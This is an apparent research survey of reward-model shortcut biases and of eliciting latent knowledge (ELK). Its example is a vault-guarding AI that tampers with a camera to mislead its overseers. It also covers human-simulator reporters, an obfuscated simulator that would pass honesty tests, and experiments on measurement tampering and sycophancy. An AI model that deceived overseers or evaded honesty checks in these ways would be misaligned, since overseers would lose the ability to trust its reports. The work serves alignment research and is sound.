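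To estimate the information, a small network $q$ learns to predict the attribute from the hidden states. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat I(H;b)=\frac1B\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid H_i)-\frac1B\sum_j\log q(b_j\mid H_i)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well $q$ predicts each pair's own attribute, and the second how well the same prediction fits the attributes of all the pairs in the batch. If the hidden states reveal nothing about $b$, the two are equal on average. Training alternates between improving $q$ and updating the reward model to lower its preference loss plus $\lambda\hat I$. (The loss printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would increase the information, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

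The deficient reference is now just a label, so it cannot have learned useful content. But someone has to name the bias and measure it in every pair. The estimate is an upper bound only when $q$ predicts well, and $q$, like an adversary, can miss an attribute that the hidden states still contain. The penalty also does not condition on the correct preference, so it penalizes the legitimate link between length and quality too.

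Li, Cheng and colleagues tested DIR on biases involving length, format and sycophantic phrasing. They report that it reduced all three and improved performance on general benchmarks after reinforcement learning. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) addresses only length, by learning the non-linear curve that relates length to reward and then correcting for it.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses InfoRM, a 2024 method that compresses the reward model's representation to keep only what helps predict preferences, without naming any bias to remove. Li, Cheng and colleagues object that this can't guarantee the removal of a particular bias. Length helps predict preferences in the training data, so there is no clear reason why compression alone would discard it. InfoRM does offer a way to detect responses that exploit the reward model,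 because they tend to lie far from ordinary responses in the compressed representation.

### Rewards that ignore the prompt

A reward model can also score a response without using the prompt, much as a hypothesis-only classifier predicts a label without using the premise. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a strong reward model on its own training data after replacing the prompts with other prompts. The gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses stayed centred on its original value.

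They split the gap $\Delta r$ into a part that depends only on the responses and a part that also needs the prompt:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{prompt}}(x,y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2).$$

Many splits are possible. They choose the one in which the prompt-related part favours neither response on average:

$$\mathbb E_{x\mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12.$$

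If three prompts are equally plausible for a pair of responses and give gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the prompt-free part is 2 and the prompt-related parts are −1, 0 and 1. A binary search finds the prompt-free part without training another model. Choosing the prompts is harder, since a long, specific response suits few prompts other than its own. The method samples prompts from the dataset and weights each by how likely it is to produce the two responses.

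Mao and colleagues change which pairs the reward model trains on, rather than subtracting the prompt-free part or adding a penalty. At each step they update the model on the pairs with the smallest prompt-free gaps and return the others to the pool for later. This favours pairs that the model can't yet separate using the responses alone. They report a more accurate reward model and better language models after training, and in toy examples the prompt-free part matched the biases they had built in.

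Other tests have given conflicting results on how far reward models ignore the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question from mathematical problems generally changed the scores less than deleting solution steps did. However, a worked solution often reveals the question, which weakens this as evidence that the models ignore the prompt. *Poolwise* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. It paired responses with their own prompts, other prompts and a generic prompt, and found that the match between a response and its own prompt had the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times that of the response itself.

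The two results are compatible, because *Poolwise* measures scores and Mao and colleagues measure the gaps between them. Suppose two responses score 8 and 6 with their own prompt, and 3 and 1 with an unrelated one. The prompt changes each score by 5 points, but the gap stays at 2. A reward model can therefore give off-topic responses lower scores and still rank two relevant responses by style.

However, an unchanged gap does not prove that it does so. If neither response answers the new prompt, even a careful judge might prefer the better-written one. A stronger test would use two prompts that both responses could answer but that should reverse their ranking, such as a request for a detailed explanation and a request for a one-line answer.

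## When the shortcut is predicting what a human would say

Many models learn from answers that people have labelled. Such a model can learn to answer truthfully, or it can learn the shortcut of predicting what a person would believe. Both give the same answers wherever people are right. To build a shifted test set, researchers need correct labels for cases where the shortcut fails, but those are the cases where people are mistaken, so people cannot label them correctly.

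Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI alignment research organisation. They abbreviated the problem's name to ELK.

### The diamond vault

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* receives the camera feed and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these actions protect the diamond, but others might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. They argue that the predictor must represent the tampering internally, because it could not otherwise predict the misleading video.

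To obtain this knowledge, the designers train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on scenes that people understand well enough to label. Two very different reporters fit these labels:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the scene into an answer. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
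- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Scene | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Thief takes it after hacking the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain scenes like the first two but not the third, because people would label the third one wrongly.

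A penalty on the reporter's answers to the training examples cannot distinguish a reporter that gives the correct answer from one that predicts what a person would say, either. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $B$ what a person would believe and $M$ the reporter's answer. If the labels are always right, then $M=B=Y$ on every training example for both reporters. For both, the mutual information with the shortcut, $I(M;B)$, is therefore as high as it can be, and the conditional mutual information, $I(M;B\mid Y)$, is zero. A useful penalty has to depend on how the reporter works internally or how it behaves on scenes without labels.

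If people sometimes mislabel the training scenes, the human simulator has an advantage because it reproduces their mistakes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* for idealised agents that always act optimally for their training objective. If the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, every such agent simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a simulator, provided that the training process does not favour some equally capable agents over others.

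The second result doesn't show how likely this outcome is. It also doesn't rule out methods that select a reporter based on its internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this kind of feedback.

### Penalising reporters that help to predict people

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describe one group of proposals that would penalise a reporter for being useful in predicting what people believe. A human simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning, so its internal workings should help another model to predict people. There are three ways to test for this:

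1. An auxiliary model reads the reporter's activations and tries to predict human behaviour. The better it does, the larger the reporter's penalty.
2. A search finds how far one must change the reporter before it predicts people well. A small distance suggests that it was already simulating them.
3. A comparison looks for structural similarities between the reporter and a model known to predict people accurately.

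The first test uses an adversary, and the third compares the reporter with a deficient model. The second could be made precise by measuring the smallest change $\delta$ to the reporter's parameters $\theta$ that brings its loss at predicting people, $\mathcal L_{\text{people}}$, below a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$d(\theta)=\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathcal L_{\text{people}}(\theta+\delta)\le\epsilon.$$

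Training would then reward a large $d(\theta)$.

All three tests need a definition of "predicting people" that differs from "answering correctly", because an honest reporter also predicts human answers whenever people are right. The prize results suggest using people's answers to questions they are unsure about, which the training data leave out, or their estimates of their own uncertainty. Suppose the video is blurred and a person would be 60% confident the diamond is there, while the predictor represents its position exactly. A human simulator has to work out something like the 60%, which a direct translator doesn't need.

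Another group of proposals applied a similar idea to the reporter's input. A compressor reduces the predictor's activations to a summary that contains enough information to answer many questions. Training penalizes the compressor if another model can reconstruct the camera's observations from the summary. Without those observations, the reporter should find it harder to simulate a person watching the video. But the compressor could run that simulation and pass on only the person's conclusions. The Alignment Research Center was unsure whether this would be computationally feasible, and it awarded these proposals a prize. The three tests above received only honourable mentions because the Center had found a stronger counterexample to them.

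### The obfuscated human simulator

The counterexample is a human simulator that none of the tests can recognise:

1. Start with a human simulator that fits every training label.
2. Rewrite it so that it gives the same answers but its parts are useless for any other task. In the extreme case, a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation would let others run the program without being able to adapt it. The Alignment Research Center notes that simpler forms of obfuscation would defeat each of the three tests.
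3. Apply the tests. The auxiliary model cannot make use of the activations, and the program's structure no longer resembles a known predictor of people. No small change turns it into one either, because undoing the obfuscation can be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.
4. Compare it with the direct translator, which also passes. If the original simulator was much simpler and faster than the translator, the obfuscated version can still be simpler and faster too.

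For example, suppose the simulator takes 1,000 bits to specify, obfuscating it takes another 2,000, and the translator takes 10,000. The obfuscated simulator then takes 3,000 bits, so a preference for simple models would still select it over the translator.

The argument depends on this gap. If obfuscation required 12,000 bits instead, the translator would be simpler and the counterexample would fail. The argument also assumes that the network can implement the obfuscated program and that training favours simple or fast solutions.

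The Alignment Research Center was looking for a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected a proposal if it found a possible counterexample, "regardless of how likely" that counterexample was. The counterexample therefore shows that passing the tests does not guarantee honesty, but it is not a prediction of what training would produce.

Ordinary training, without any of these penalties, probably would not produce the obfuscated simulator. Obfuscation makes the model more complex without lowering its loss, so a plain human simulator would be more likely. A penalty makes some hiding more plausible. Encoders trained against an adversary have kept information in forms that the adversary missed, although new probes could recover much of it. Strong obfuscation would be much harder to reach, because gradient descent would have to get there through small changes that each lower the loss,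 and a half-finished obfuscation may give little protection. Whether training could get that far is an open empirical question.

### Reusing what the model knows about language

Penalizing everything that helps predict people could also make honest answers harder, because the direct translator needs information about how people use language. It must connect its representation of the room with words such as "diamond" and "pedestal".

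The human simulator can require less computation because a detailed model of the world already includes people who speak. It only has to look up what they would say, and it can show the question to a simulated person as a string of characters without interpreting it.

Christiano illustrated the problem in 2021 with invented numbers. In his example, the model of the world takes about a trillion bits to specify. The honest policy needs another 10,000 bits to connect this model with language, while the human simulator needs only 1,000 bits to find the relevant part of it. A preference for simplicity then favours the simulator by 9,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the total.

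This may overstate the problem. Hubinger (2021, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*) thought it very plausible that the honest policy could read its knowledge of language from the simulated people, which would remove most of the simulator's advantage. But this might fail if the model represents people as collections of neurons, where rules of language are hard to find. It might also fail if the model represents human reasoning together with its biases, because an honest policy that copied the reasoning would also copy its mistakes.

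Christiano's proposal was to make the knowledge of language pay for itself. The model has two outputs, or heads, one for honest answers and one for predicted human answers, and the specification proceeds in two stages:

1. Specify both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions.
2. Specify the rest of the world model, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training questions.

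The honest head already determines what the words mean. In the second stage, the simulated people must use language in the same way, so the model does not have to specify that part of their behaviour again. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ possible descriptions of people would agree with the honest head, the condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

$$\left(\frac N2+11{,}000\right)+\left(\frac N2-10{,}000\right)=N+1{,}000,$$

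which is the same as for the human simulator alone. Unlike the penalties in the prize proposals, this method leaves the model's knowledge of people intact and makes the honest policy cheaper.

Equal complexity doesn't make training favour the honest head for giving answers, so Christiano added a second labelling process. The simple process uses a person's answers, while the complex one also uses further recordings, other people's answers and AI assistance. The two heads have to agree only on a small dataset where the simple process is right. The head that gives the answers must also fit a larger dataset, which includes cases where the complex process revealed mistakes in the simple one. A simulator of the simple process would fail on those cases. Simulating the complex process would work, but in Christiano's example that takes 2,000 bits, compared with 1,000 for the honest arrangement.

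Christiano called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that the details would hold up. Hubinger, who worked on the idea with him, found several ways they could fail.

The most serious problem with the original version is that a dishonest model can also exploit the agreement condition. Its heads can be defined so that they agree only if one part of each training input is predictable from the rest. The condition then forces the second stage to describe the world accurately, and the dishonest model saves bits without learning to answer honestly. An honest model could save bits the same way, but this saving may overlap with the one from requiring agreement with the honest head. If predicting the inputs already requires most of the knowledge of language, requiring that agreement saves little more.

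Hubinger repaired this by requiring agreement on all possible inputs, so that the condition contains no information about the training data. But people cannot answer every possible question correctly, so the heads should have to agree only where the simulated person would understand the question. The easiest way to satisfy that condition is to simulate people who understand nothing, because then the heads never have to agree. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it was close to fatal for the repaired version. A possible solution is to require agreement on basic facts about the world, if someone can define these without referring to a model of people.

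A model could also save bits by describing people who avoid complicated situations. For example, if simulated people never choose to live for a million years, the model doesn't have to work out what they would say at that age. It would still fit the training data, which contain no such cases. Christiano suggested reducing this incentive by stopping the agreement loss from changing the honest head. Hubinger's mathematical version of this fix only halves the benefit of such avoidance, which may not be enough.

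The calculation also assumes that the model can divide its parameters between the two stages with almost no overhead. Hubinger thought that networks whose two parts could grow separately, with a penalty proportional to their size, might solve this problem.

### Hiding information about people

If the model knew very little about people, it could not easily simulate them. Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considered this approach and argued against it. ("Instrumental policy" is a broader term for a policy that answers so as to score well in training, such as the human simulator.)

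One objection is that a model could learn something about how people think and which concepts they use from objects they have made. It could then use this information to predict their answers, which might produce a policy somewhere between the honest one and the simulator.

Even a model that starts with no information about people can infer how they see the world from the training answers. It could then predict what a person would observe and base its answers on that, leaving out any other information it has.

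Christiano also distrusted any method whose safety depends on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He was more optimistic about making the training process hard to simulate by including other AI systems in it. He compared this to hiding a secret key rather than the details of a protocol. He accepted that hiding information would avoid some of his arguments for why honesty is hard to learn, and he was prepared to return to the idea if other approaches failed.

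Instead of withholding the information, designers could train the model to discard it, using an adversary that tries to recover it from the model's activations. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that this works only if the adversary does not already have the information.

For most shortcuts, this condition is easy to meet. Whether a hypothesis contains a negation varies between examples, so an adversary that sees only an encoding has to learn the answer from it. What people are like in general does not vary between training examples. If $X$ is a fixed fact, its entropy is zero, so

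$$I(z;X)\le H(X)=0$$

for every representation $z$, even one that describes people in detail. To measure the information properly, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different kinds of people.

An alternative is to train the adversary to answer questions about people, but then it might learn the facts during training and answer correctly without using the model's activations. Limiting the adversary's training time or computing power would make this harder, but would also make it easier for the model to hide the information.

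The auxiliary model in the prize proposals partly avoids this difficulty, because what a person would believe varies from video to video. But it can succeed even when the reporter is honest. If the reporter's activations reveal what the video shows, an auxiliary model that already knows how people reason can predict their beliefs. A fairer test would compare its accuracy when given the reporter's activations with its accuracy when given only the video.

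### Experiments with a modelled overseer

A brief search found no experiment from 2023 to 2026 that used a model of a weak or deceived overseer as the negative reference, though related experiments address other parts of the problem. The search did not cover work on weak supervisors training stronger models.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built tests for detecting when an AI system has manipulated measurements such as a camera feed. They acknowledge that the tests do not cover training an AI to avoid manipulation. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) evaluates an observer that tries to recover what a language model believes when its training encourages it to say something else. One test uses 1,500 moral dilemmas in which the model may change its judgement to match the user's. Unlike a negative reference,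 which would model the overseer's beliefs, this observer models the AI system's.

The closest experiment is in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026). During training, each prompt describes the overseer's weakness. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a better overseer. Training therefore conditions on the weak overseer rather than penalising the model for resembling it.

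In one test, a language model with 7 billion parameters judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned $s$, a measure of how easily the overseer was misled. During training, $s$ varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. In the final test, the prompt described an overseer with $s=0$. One control received no description and another received descriptions in random order. The averages for the trained models are over nine runs:

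| Training | False positives (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| No description | 47.9 | 51.5 |
| Random descriptions | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6 | 73.8 |

The figures in each of the first two rows add up to about 100%, which suggests that these models accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. Correct descriptions helped a lot on average, but in three of the nine runs the model still tended to agree.

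In a second test, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles with labels that described the slant. When they asked it for unbiased writing, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. Before any training on the slanted articles, the figure was 82.0%.

The Alignment Research Center had already objected to methods of this kind in the prize results. A model trained on judgements labelled with the overseer's quality may learn to simulate each overseer, then behave badly when the label describes one that never occurred in training. The addition test includes an unseen level of quality, but it is close to the levels used in training. Whenever $s$ was below 1, the training reward already favoured rejecting wrong answers, so the designers had to know which answers were wrong. Nobody could reward the vault's reporter in this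 way for revealing a theft the overseers had missed.
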